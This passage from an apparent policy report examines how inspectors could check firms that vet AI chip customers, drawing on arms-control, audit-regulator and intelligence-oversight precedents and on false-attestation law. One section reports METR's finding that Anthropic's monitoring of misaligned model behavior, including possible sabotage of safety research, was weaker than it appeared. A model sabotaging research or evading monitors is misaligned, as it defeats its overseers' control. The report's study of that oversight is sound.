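The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The two sides then negotiate the boundary of the inspection area, while the inspectors can watch the exits so that nobody drives evidence away. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They then have up to 84 hours on the site, unless both sides agree to more, and they negotiate with the host where they may go and what they may examine.

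The host can clear papers off desks, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned or controlled substances. It can also limit the inspectors to a set number of buildings or rooms, but the inspectors choose which ones. If a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors choose five, they have a 25 percent chance of entering the one building that hides a weapons laboratory. If the work is spread over three buildings, the chance of entering at least one of them rises to 60 percent.

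A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern some other way. It might lift one corner of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. An intermediary could similarly show only the page of a customer's contract that names the user of the chips, with the prices covered. If it would not show a shareholder's passport, it could let the inspector check the name against the company register.

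No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, so experience with these rules comes mostly from exercises in which nobody had a real weapon to hide.

Nuclear inspectors have used managed access in real inspections. Since 1997, states have been able to add the Additional Protocol to their basic inspection agreement with the IAEA. It lets the agency visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if its inspectors are already there. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or designs that would help someone build a bomb. The limits must still allow the agency to obtain "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

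Uranium enrichment plants had a similar arrangement earlier. Their centrifuge designs are commercial secrets and would help a country that wanted a bomb. In the early 1980s, a group of countries with this technology agreed with the inspectorates to let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice and walk along an agreed route. From there, inspectors could see whether anyone had changed the pipework to make bomb-grade uranium, without studying the centrifuges.

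This works because an inspector would see the violation from the route. With compute customers, whether limited access is enough depends on what the regulator wants to find out. An inspector can often find out who owns a customer from a few pages of register extracts, but may need contracts, emails and bank records to find out who uses the chips. The regulator should decide what evidence it needs before it agrees to any limits on access.

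The IAEA's experience at Parchin, an Iranian military site, shows how delay can weaken an inspection. The agency suspected past weapons research in one building and asked for access in early 2012. It got samples in September 2015, taken by Iranian staff while the agency monitored the process. By then Iran had done extensive work at the site, and the agency concluded that this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. The delay of three and a half years did more harm than the limits on sampling. Intermediaries can avoid similar suspicion of altering evidence by sealing their files when they issue each pass.

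### China and the American audit inspectors

China kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for years, partly on the ground that auditors' working papers might contain state secrets. In December 2021, the PCAOB determined that Chinese authorities would allow access only under a cooperative agreement but persistently took positions that kept the two sides from finalizing such agreements or fully carrying them out. Until then, the PCAOB had never completed a full inspection of a firm headquartered in mainland China, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*.

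Congress had already passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, after Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, was found earlier that year to have invented about $300 million in sales. The SEC explains that the act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority is blocking its inspections, and that companies using the affected auditors must then make special disclosures. If a company used such an auditor for three consecutive years, the SEC would have to ban trading in its shares. Congress shortened this period to two years in December 2022.

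The threat seems to have worked. On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a Statement of Protocol, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB'S Vacating 2021 Determination Under HFCAA Lowers the Risk of Delisting* (2022). Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said the agreement gave complete access "with no loopholes and no exceptions", as Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’* reported. But China's securities regulator said the Americans would get the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews.

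The PCAOB tested the agreement that autumn. It sent 32 staff to Hong Kong to inspect two firms, according to *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China Based Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Winston. TMTPost reported that the PCAOB chose KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong without consulting the Chinese government, and that its staff could see complete working papers and keep what they needed. The PCAOB also chose its own witnesses. It gave the Chinese regulator a list of them on August 22, four days before the agreement, and finished taking their testimony on November 11, as planned.

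For a few kinds of sensitive information, such as personal details, the PCAOB applied "view-only" procedures it had already used in other countries. The inspector reads the whole passage but does not take a copy. This is much better for the inspector than redaction, which could hide the fact that makes an audit unsound. But if the audit firm later disputes a finding, the inspector has no document to support it. An inspector of compute intermediaries would therefore need some way to preserve view-only pages, such as a sealed copy kept at the intermediary.

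In the first reports, published in May 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they had reviewed, a rate that Williams called unacceptable, according to Nicodemus in Compliance Week. With only eight audits, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47 to almost 100 percent, and inspectors tend to pick risky audits. Williams also said that first inspections in other countries had turned up similar numbers of problems. Still, the result is some evidence that the access was real, because inspectors would probably have found fewer deficiencies if someone had carefully cleaned up the files beforehand.

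The board then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*, mostly because staff at two of the firms had shared answers on internal training tests. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over audit work for Luckin and two other companies.

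American officials have since grown more doubtful. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement. In October, the PCAOB's current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin, reports that this was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board and that the Americans repeated that they would not lower their standards there. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement. Inspections continue, but neither government treats the access as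 permanent.

Securing access to Chinese firms took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress", according to the *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022). The PCAOB had the legal right to inspect throughout, but the firms could ignore it with little consequence until their clients risked losing their American listings. A government that makes inspection a condition of a compute intermediary's license has this leverage from the first day. It has much less over a foreign intermediary whose own government forbids it to cooperate, unless it refuses to recognize that intermediary's passes.

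### Judges in the secret services

Britain uses cleared inspectors to check its own intelligence agencies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees how more than 600 public authorities, including MI5 (the domestic security service), police forces and local councils, use powers such as phone tapping. The prime minister appoints the commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, for a three-year term. The commissioner's inspectors visit the authorities and sample their applications and records, and officials must by law give them the documents and help they need.

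The public sees only an annual report. The prime minister can leave out passages that would harm national security, after consulting the commissioner, but must tell Parliament whether anything is missing.

The system has had one very public failure. In February 2019, MI5 told the commissioner, then Adrian Fulford, that it had serious problems in how it stored and deleted surveillance data. Fulford sent in inspectors and concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully. In 2023, a tribunal found that the unlawful handling went back to late 2014 and that senior people in MI5 had known of the risks for years. Earlier inspections had not uncovered the problem, even though the inspectors were cleared to see everything relevant.

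The inspectors had mostly examined whether the agencies had good reason for each warrant, but the fault was in the computer systems that held the results. An inspector reviewing files on compute customers could likewise read hundreds of well-argued files without noticing that the software behind them uses an outdated blacklist. Unrestricted access is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know where to look, so the law should also require intermediaries to report their own failures, as MI5 eventually did.

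### METR at Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to admit outside reviewers too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, reviewed part of an internal risk report by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The part covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any passage. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

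METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 15, 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and training, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a higher risk.

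Part of the review depended on material the public could not see. The internal report described cases of worrying model behavior and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading these examples, the reviewers judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested and thought a model was more likely to sabotage safety research in two particular ways. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld and that testers attack the monitoring system from end to end.

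An outsider with the public version could have agreed that the risk was low and still trusted the monitoring too much. The same can happen with an intermediary, who may truthfully report that a senior analyst reviewed every suspicious customer when the files show that each review took two minutes.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced broader terms. 春夏冬 reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic excludes customer data, legally privileged advice and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It says that sharing architecture with evaluators who also work with other companies risks a leak, and that architecture seldom matters for judging risk. METR must keep the six apart from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

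Under these terms, Anthropic can no longer veto publication. It can demand redactions only within categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into them. METR may publish its opinion on whether the redactions were justified.

The first results show that inspectors' freedom to publish has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible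 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, even though it held a veto, but cut a great deal in November, when it had no veto. This is probably because the November assessment drew on far more sensitive material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how free a reviewer is. The statement about what the redactions affected is more useful, and METR had already included one in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A compute inspector could similarly state in every report whether any finding rests on evidence that the regulator has not seen.

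### Who the inspectors work for

The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s relied mostly on staff lent by governments. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi officials. That December, the UN replaced the commission with a new one that employed its inspectors directly.

If the export-control office employed the inspectors of compute intermediaries, foreign customers would probably suspect the same. If the intermediary paid them, they would have the conflict of interest that spoiled the audits in Gujarat. Employing them through a separate public body with its own budget, or a nonprofit funded by a compulsory levy, avoids both problems. AI companies have not yet solved this funding problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, although it would prefer a pooled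 fund or government money in the long run, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic is also discussing with nonprofits such as METR whether they could pay for part of a trial themselves.

Someone also has to investigate the inspectors' background, debts and foreign ties before clearing them, and normally only a government can do this. The inspected side can have a say too, as under the Additional Protocol, which gives a state three months to reject an inspector the IAEA proposes. An intermediary could have a few such objections each year, for example against a rival's former employee. If it had unlimited objections, it could choose its own inspectors.

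Clearance also lets an inspector compare the government's secret list of suspected fronts with a customer's file and report only that the two disagree. The inspector should include some random files in each request, because otherwise the intermediary could guess from the files requested which customers the government suspects.

### The room and the notebook

In the simplest arrangement, the files never leave the intermediary. The inspector leaves any phone or laptop outside and reads the files in a closed room, on a computer without a network connection or a printer. The computer records which pages the inspector opened, so a leak can be traced to the people who saw the page. This record is sensitive because it shows which customers interested the inspector. A third party could hold it and open it only after a leak.

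The inspector needs to take notes, which can go in a numbered notebook kept in a safe at the intermediary. The safe has two locks so that neither side can read or change the notebook alone. If someone disputes a finding months later, the inspector can return to the notebook.

Inspectors often need to ask questions as well as read documents. When the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it received the unedited text and 110 pages of extra material, and still asked more than 70 further questions over two months, according to 春夏冬. The inspector should therefore be able to interview the analyst who approved a customer, without the analyst's manager in the room.

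An inspector's report can be short enough to reveal very little of the underlying data. Suppose the inspector marks each file on a form as supported, unsupported or unclear. For 300 files, the form can carry at most about 475 bits of information, as much as 60 typed characters, so even a dishonest inspector could hardly use it to smuggle out a customer list. But a regulator that wants to correct an intermediary also has to know which step went wrong, and each field added to show this leaves a little more room to leak data. The intermediary can check the form for customer secrets before it leaves the building, provided the intermediary cannot change the answers.

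### What else the findings may be used for

A customer will be less willing to show inspectors its records if they may share them with other agencies, such as the tax office. The 2022 agreement with China lets the PCAOB share information with the SEC, which can use it to bring cases. That suits an audit regulator, whose findings often point to securities fraud. A narrower rule is probably better for compute customers, allowing inspectors to use what they read only to assess the intermediary and its customers' eligibility.

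The rule will sometimes have ugly results, such as forcing an inspector who comes across proof of tax evasion to keep quiet about it. The law could allow exceptions for a few grave matters, such as a threat to life, and require a judge to approve each one. If the list of exceptions is long, customers have little reason to trust the rule.

Disputes about access need a referee, and the existing regimes differ most on this point.

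| Inspectors | Who decides what they may not see or publish | What happens if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspectors | The inspected state, after negotiation | They report the refusal, and the member states judge it |
| IAEA under the Additional Protocol | The state and the agency, by agreement | The agency's board can refer the state to the UN Security Council |
| PCAOB in China | In practice, the Chinese authorities | The PCAOB can declare its access blocked, which starts the countdown to a trading ban |
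| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, for the published report | Parliament learns that something is missing |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, within agreed categories | METR can publish its objection |

None of them has a neutral party who can rule within days. A domestic regulator could appoint one, perhaps a retired judge with a clearance, who would look at the disputed page alone and decide whether the inspector may see it. If the intermediary still refused, the file would count as failed.

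### Inspectors who leak or go soft

People with clearance can still leak, as the PCAOB staff who passed inspection lists to KPMG did despite having agreed to confidentiality rules. The risk grows with the number of readers. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 5 percent with 50 readers and 0.6 percent with six. This is a good argument for small teams, and for secrecy duties that outlast the job. Staff of the chemical weapons organization remain bound for five years after they leave. An intermediary's own analysts can leak too, and they usually far outnumber inspectors, so a few inspectors may add little to the total risk.

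Capture is harder to see. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It argues that the rules for accountants would require METR to step aside, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

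The review published a month later is some evidence against capture, since a reviewer eager to please would be unlikely to have reported that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. But METR endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion, and one critical review can't show how METR would behave if honesty put its access at risk. The point about authority also still holds, because Anthropic admitted METR voluntarily. In a licensing system, the government could make the inspector's access compulsory, so that the intermediary couldn't end it. It could also rotate inspectors, or have two teams read some of the same files independently.

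### What the limits can hide

An intermediary may also use the limits to protect itself. If the rules let it withhold 2 percent of its files as too sensitive, the corrupt intermediary, with 10,000 customers, could withhold 200 files, including those of its five favored clients.

The regulator can counter this by drawing its sample from all the files first and considering requests to withhold files only afterward. It can also have its most trusted inspector read every withheld file, even if it checks few others. A random draw of 300 files has only a 14 percent chance of including any of the five clients, while reading all 200 withheld files would catch any of the five that the intermediary had withheld. A clever intermediary would then leave the five among the ordinary files, where they are as likely to be sampled as any other customer.

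A refusal to cooperate can also count as evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that a party may refuse to cooperate rather than let inspectors find a violation, and that the nuclear regime offers a precedent for presuming such a party has something to hide. They add that the agreement can make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Counting a refusal against an intermediary seems fair only if it had another way to satisfy the inspector and did not use it, since some refusals protect genuine secrets.

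Even inspectors with full access can be deceived. A 2026 US indictment alleges that inspectors of AI servers were shown replicas in place of machines already smuggled to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) advises inspectors to check the credentials of the people who receive them, examine serial-number stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment runs. If a managed-access agreement forbade inspectors to touch the servers, they could not do that last test, and the operator would have to prove in some other way that the machines work.

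## False attestations in court: cases, penalties and the limits of liability

An inspector who discovers a false attestation still needs a law that penalizes it and evidence that will hold up in court. American authorities have pursued auditors, consultants and defense contractors over attestations in recent years. The four cases described here all ended in settlements, so no court tested the evidence at trial.

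### An audit firm that copied its files

BF Borgers had the eighth-largest client list of any US audit firm, as Foley reported in the Financial Times. Its audit reports stated that it had followed the PCAOB's standards. The SEC (2024) found that this was false in reports included in more than 500 company filings. On the owner's instructions, staff copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals that the reviewers never gave. One staff member entered all the sign-offs within seconds, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*.

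The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Benjamin Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Both accepted a permanent ban from auditing for SEC purposes.

Inspectors had found problems at BF Borgers much earlier. PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reports that all ten of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence, as had eight of the nine reviewed in 2019. In one audit, the firm completed many of its procedures after it released its opinion. In another, the firm's staff noted that some accounting entries lacked proper documents or a business purpose, but did not consider whether this pointed to fraud. Between the two inspections, the firm's listed clients grew in number from 80 to 168.

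The SEC acted more than 16 months after the date of the second report. In the meantime, Canada's audit regulator barred the firm, and Colorado's accountancy board fined its owner $5,000. A licensing law for compute intermediaries could shorten a delay like this by suspending a firm's right to take new customers when, say, half of its inspected files are unsupported.

### A warning removed from a report

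Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired a consulting unit of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to review its past payments involving sanctioned countries such as Iran and Sudan. The bank planned to give the results to regulators, who would use them in setting its fine. Posner (2014) points out that the bank also chose the consultant and paid for the work. According to Nicodemus, PwC's team learned in the 11th month of the 12-month job that bank employees had instructions to strip wire messages of information that would trigger a sanctions alert. A review of the stripped messages could easily miss the payments it was supposed to find.

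PwC's draft warned regulators about the instructions. WealthBriefing reported that, under pressure from the bank, PwC replaced the warning with what New York's bank regulator later called a "nondescript reference". The deleted material included an English translation of the instructions, which concerned "enemy countries" of the United States, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Japanese bank to pay U.S. $315M in laundering case*.

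The New York Department of Financial Services settled with Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi for $250 million in June 2013 and learned only afterward that the bank had told PwC to hide information, according to the department's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2018). In August 2014, PwC agreed to pay $25 million and accept a two-year suspension from certain consulting work for banks in the state, according to Reuters' *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*. The bank paid another $315 million for its role, according to American Banker's *Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi to Pay $315M to N.Y. Regulator*.

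According to the settlement, PwC's work lacked the "objectivity, integrity, and autonomy" expected of consultants, but the regulator apparently found no violation of law. The regulator had leverage because it could decide which consultants saw confidential records about the banks it supervised. Licensing compute intermediaries would give a government similar power, even where no statute covers the deception.

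### Security scores that were too good

American defense contractors grade their own computer security against a federal standard with 110 requirements. A company that meets all of them scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It admitted these facts in 2025 and paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. A whistleblower had sued on the government's behalf and received $851,000 of the settlement. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE*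 describes the settlement as the first of its kind based on a failure to update a score promptly after an outsider found a lower one.

The gap was even wider at LOGZONE, an Alabama company that gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021 but scored −170 in a government assessment in February 2024, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). The $507,144 settlement equals about three-quarters of the value of the two Navy contracts involved, which was about $680,000 according to 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors*. The claims against LOGZONE remain allegations, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace also agreed to pay just over $2 million, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million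 Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*.

| Case | False or disputed statement | What exposed it | Time from statement to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF Borgers | Audits followed PCAOB standards | Investigators found copied working papers, after two bad inspections | Up to 40 months |
| PwC | Report to regulators, without its warning | Drafts and emails, in a second investigation | About six years |
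| MORSECORP | Security score of 104 | A whistleblower, with a consultant's score on file | About four years |
| LOGZONE | Security score of 110 | The government repeated the assessment | Almost five years |

In three of the four cases, the proof came from the signer's own records. In the fourth, it came from government assessors who examined the contractor's systems. A regulator that receives only a yes or a no would have had none of this evidence. MORSECORP's behavior also suggests that it would be useful to require intermediaries to report, within a few days, any second opinion that contradicts a pass. These are only the cases that came to light, so they can't show which false attestations remain hidden or how many there are.

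### The laws a false pass might break

The broadest American statute, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. "Material" means capable of influencing the government's decision. The maximum prison term is normally five years. The speaker does not have to be under oath or ask for money, so an intermediary that knowingly sent a government office a false passing result would be an obvious target for prosecution.

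The wording of an attestation affects how easily a prosecutor can prove it false. "In our opinion, this customer is eligible" is hard to prove false, because the prosecutor has to show that the signer did not hold the opinion or misled the reader about its basis. "We obtained the shareholder list from the company register on March 3" is a factual claim that a prosecutor can check. In the Borgers case, the SEC could similarly show that the firm had not done the work it described, so it did not have to show that any client's accounts were wrong.

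Export law separately prohibits false statements to the Bureau of Industry and Security, made directly or through somebody else, in an investigation, in export documents or in connection with an activity that the export regulations cover. It also treats every statement as continuing in effect, so a person who learns of a material change must tell the bureau in writing. Willful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bureau can also impose civil penalties of about $370,000 per violation (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

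Under that rule, an intermediary that certified Megaspeed on a Friday might have had to correct the certificate on Monday, depending on whether the certificate supported something the regulations cover. A pass used to ship chips to a data center without a license probably would. A pass used only to rent out chips that had been there for years is a harder case, and the November 2026 rule is too new for anyone to have tested it.

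The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. A knowingly false certification can bring up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a willful one up to 20 years and $5 million. The signature makes it harder for executives to blame subordinates, but it does not prove what they knew. In 2003, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth became the first chief executive charged under this provision, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. He denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of the company's finance chiefs testified that he knew.

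The act's certification rule covers companies that file reports with the SEC, so a private vetting firm would need a separate rule. An executive could certify every quarter that the firm had followed its procedures and reported all known errors.

### An intermediary that sends the government no bill

The False Claims Act, which prosecutors used against the defense contractors, creates the strongest incentives of these laws. A person who knowingly submits a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim (2025 figures). According to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented the whistleblower against MORSECORP, a private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers.

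The act, however, concerns claims for government money. In the LOGZONE case, the invoices became the basis for liability, according to National Law Review. An intermediary that charges its customers and sends the government a list of passes for free submits no invoice, so it can lie on the list without making a claim on the Treasury.

Lawyers could try to get around this. If a federal agency rents chips from a compute provider on condition that all the provider's customers are eligible, a false pass might cause the provider to submit a false bill. The complaint against MORSECORP made a similar argument about statements to its prime contractors, which dealt directly with the government, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. But most compute customers are not part of a provider's contract with the government, and the lie has to matter to the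 payment.

The act also covers false records that help someone avoid paying the government. That provision is unlikely to apply here, because courts generally require an existing duty to pay, and a fine not yet imposed does not count.

A central pool that pays intermediaries, like the one in Gujarat, could change whether the act applies. In *Wisconsin Bell v. Heath* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a school internet fund financed by compulsory contributions from telephone companies. It ruled that requests for money from the fund could be claims under the act because more than $100 million in the fund had come through the Treasury. The act might still not cover a pool that held only customers' levies, if none of the money passed through the Treasury.

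Even if the act applied, it would fit the problem badly, because a lax intermediary could owe far more than a corrupt one. Suppose the government pays an intermediary $5,000 per customer and receives one bill for each. If the corrupt intermediary sells five passes, a court could award three times $5,000 plus a $28,000 penalty for each, or $215,000 in all. That is about 2% of the $10 million it would make by selling the passes at $2 million each. If the lax intermediary billed for ownership checks that it skipped for all 10,000 customers, it could owe $150 million in triple damages and at least $140 million in penalties. That could ruin the firm, although a court might reduce the total as excessive.

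A government that wants a suitable penalty would therefore need a new statute. The statute should make it an offense to knowingly sign a false attestation, whether or not public money is involved. It could base the fine on what the signer gained or on the value of the customer's computing, because harm to national security has no market price.

### What the signer has to know

Most of these laws punish knowledge, so an intermediary's best defense is usually that it did not know. Lawyers distinguish several states of mind, and a single false pass could result from any of them:

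| State of mind | Example in a customer file | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The analyst knows that a blacklisted company owns the customer and signs for money | Criminal and civil liability |
| Deliberate avoidance | The analyst suspects a front and leaves the register extract unopened | Usually treated as knowledge |
| Recklessness | The firm never requests register extracts | Enough for the False Claims Act, but usually not for a conviction |
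| Negligence | The analyst tries most spellings of a director's name but misses one | License or contract penalties, if any |

The Supreme Court set out two requirements for deliberate avoidance in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Laziness alone does not meet this test, because a lazy analyst may not suspect anything.

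In Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024), the export lawyer Michael Huneke writes that export law has defined knowledge since 1996 to include awareness of a high probability, a standard similar to the one in American law on bribing foreign officials. He describes an August 2024 settlement in which a company paid $5.8 million after the bureau relied on that standard, and argues that exporters can no longer protect themselves just by collecting forms from their customers.

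Carlson and Huneke note in *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* that a customer's signed promise about how it will use a product is only the customer's word, and that an evader will sign it too. They also quote an audit official at a chip company who told Senate investigators that audits of distributors were "scripted". An intermediary whose script omits the question of who will use the chips might have trouble explaining the omission later.

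A firm's knowledge can be scattered among its staff. One analyst may know that a customer's director once worked for a blacklisted company, while another knows that the same company pays the customer's bills. Carlson and Huneke say that American law generally treats a firm as knowing everything its employees collectively know. Courts have been more reluctant to do this where the law requires an intent to deceive, because combining what several honest employees know does not show that any of them meant to deceive.

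A defendant can also argue that the rule was ambiguous. The Supreme Court limited this defense in 2023 in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu*, which held that False Claims Act liability depends on what the defendant believed at the time, even if a lawyer later finds a reasonable reading that would have made the claim true. Suppose an intermediary believes that a customer 48 percent owned through a holding company is under Chinese control, but approves the customer by multiplying the ownership shares. Under *SuperValu*, an email saying "we both know who runs this company" would be damaging evidence.

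### Proving a case from files the state cannot see

A pass that turns out to be false does not show what the intermediary knew when it signed. The register extracts, drafts and emails may show this, but the government agreed not to collect them.

The intermediary must first keep its records. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years. SEC rules require auditors to keep their papers for seven, including documents that contradict their conclusions. PwC's settlement came about six years after it altered its report, so a five-year rule could have let the firm destroy the drafts before then. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the PCAOB proposed in June 2026 to cut the retention period for records of audit firms' quality-control systems from seven years to five. A compute regulator would do better to require intermediaries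 to keep records for at least seven years, including drafts and superseded conclusions.

A hash shows whether anyone has changed a file, but it can't restore one that the intermediary has deleted. To make recovery possible, the intermediary can encrypt a copy of each file when it signs the pass and place it in escrow with an independent custodian. A court holds one part of the decryption key and the custodian holds the other, so neither can read the file alone. If the government persuades a judge that it has grounds to look, the court and the custodian combine their parts to open only that file.

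Deciding what grounds are sufficient to open a file is difficult. If the government must already have strong evidence that a pass was false, it may never be able to open the file that would supply that evidence. A failed covert test, a disagreement between two intermediaries or a sworn statement by an employee should probably be enough. American agencies can already issue subpoenas on fairly modest grounds, since the records usually need only be relevant to a lawful investigation.

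The judge could have a court-appointed expert read the file first and release to prosecutors only the pages that bear on the pass, under an order that forbids any other use. In Megaspeed's case, the expert might release the ownership chart and the emails about it, while the customer's prices and technical plans stayed sealed.

The government also has secrets to protect. It may know from an intercepted call that a customer is a front, and prefer to drop the case rather than reveal the source. Since 1980, judges in American criminal cases have been able to approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, provided the defendant can still mount a fair defense. Cases that depend entirely on intelligence will remain difficult.

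The government may be unable to obtain files held abroad if local law forbids the intermediary to hand them over. A license could require the intermediary to keep a copy in a country whose courts will cooperate. It could also make a missing file a violation, with the same penalty whether or not the customer was eligible. The government would then have to prove only that the intermediary signed the attestation and could not produce the file supporting it.

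This would catch careless firms more often than corrupt ones. A corrupt intermediary that prepares a perfect file for a favored client has few gaps to explain, so the government would need a bank transfer, a message or a witness to prove the sale.

### Careful or merely defensive

The threat of liability can make an examiner check more carefully or simply refuse more people. Both increase refusals, so an outsider can't tell from the number of refusals which has happened.

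A 1995 American statute made it harder to sue auditors over securities fraud and limited what many of them would have to pay. Marshall Geiger and Kannan Raghunandan found in 2001 that after the law changed, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that later went bankrupt. Those warnings would have been useful, since the companies did fail. But the study covered only bankrupt companies, so it can't show whether auditors had also been giving more needless warnings about healthy ones before the change.

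In Britain, by contrast, a 2012 study by Clive Lennox and Bing Li found no sign that audit quality fell when audit firms became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets. The firms could still be sued or lose their reputations, so the change may have reduced the threat too little to affect their work.

The danger of defensive behavior is clearest in banking, where the task is also closer to customer vetting. Banks must report suspicious transactions and can be fined for missing one. In a 2011 paper on "crying wolf", Előd Takáts showed that very high fines can lead banks to report so many harmless transactions that the reports lose their value. The data on American banks in the paper fit this explanation. Takáts proposed, among other remedies, lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report.

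The same problem would lead compute intermediaries to refuse customers needlessly. Suppose a firm earns $5,000 from passing a customer and faces a $10 million penalty for any false pass, even an honest mistake. If false passes have a 20 percent chance of being detected, the firm would lose money on average by accepting anyone with more than a 1 in 400 chance of being a front. A small foreign company with odd paperwork could easily exceed that, even after a thorough check. If the penalty applied only to knowing or reckless passes, an honest firm could accept the customer.

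The wrong penalties can also encourage paperwork. Christina Ho, who spent more than four years on the PCAOB's board, argues that its inspections focus on documentation and its enforcement on minor infractions. Her evidence, as summarized by Gibson Dunn, is that deficiency rates have risen while companies have restated their accounts less often over the past decade. That pattern could also mean that inspectors found weak audits before they did any harm. But an intermediary that fears a fine for each missing form may well spend its time on forms, when it would learn more from a phone call about who uses the chips.

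### Fewer cases in 2025

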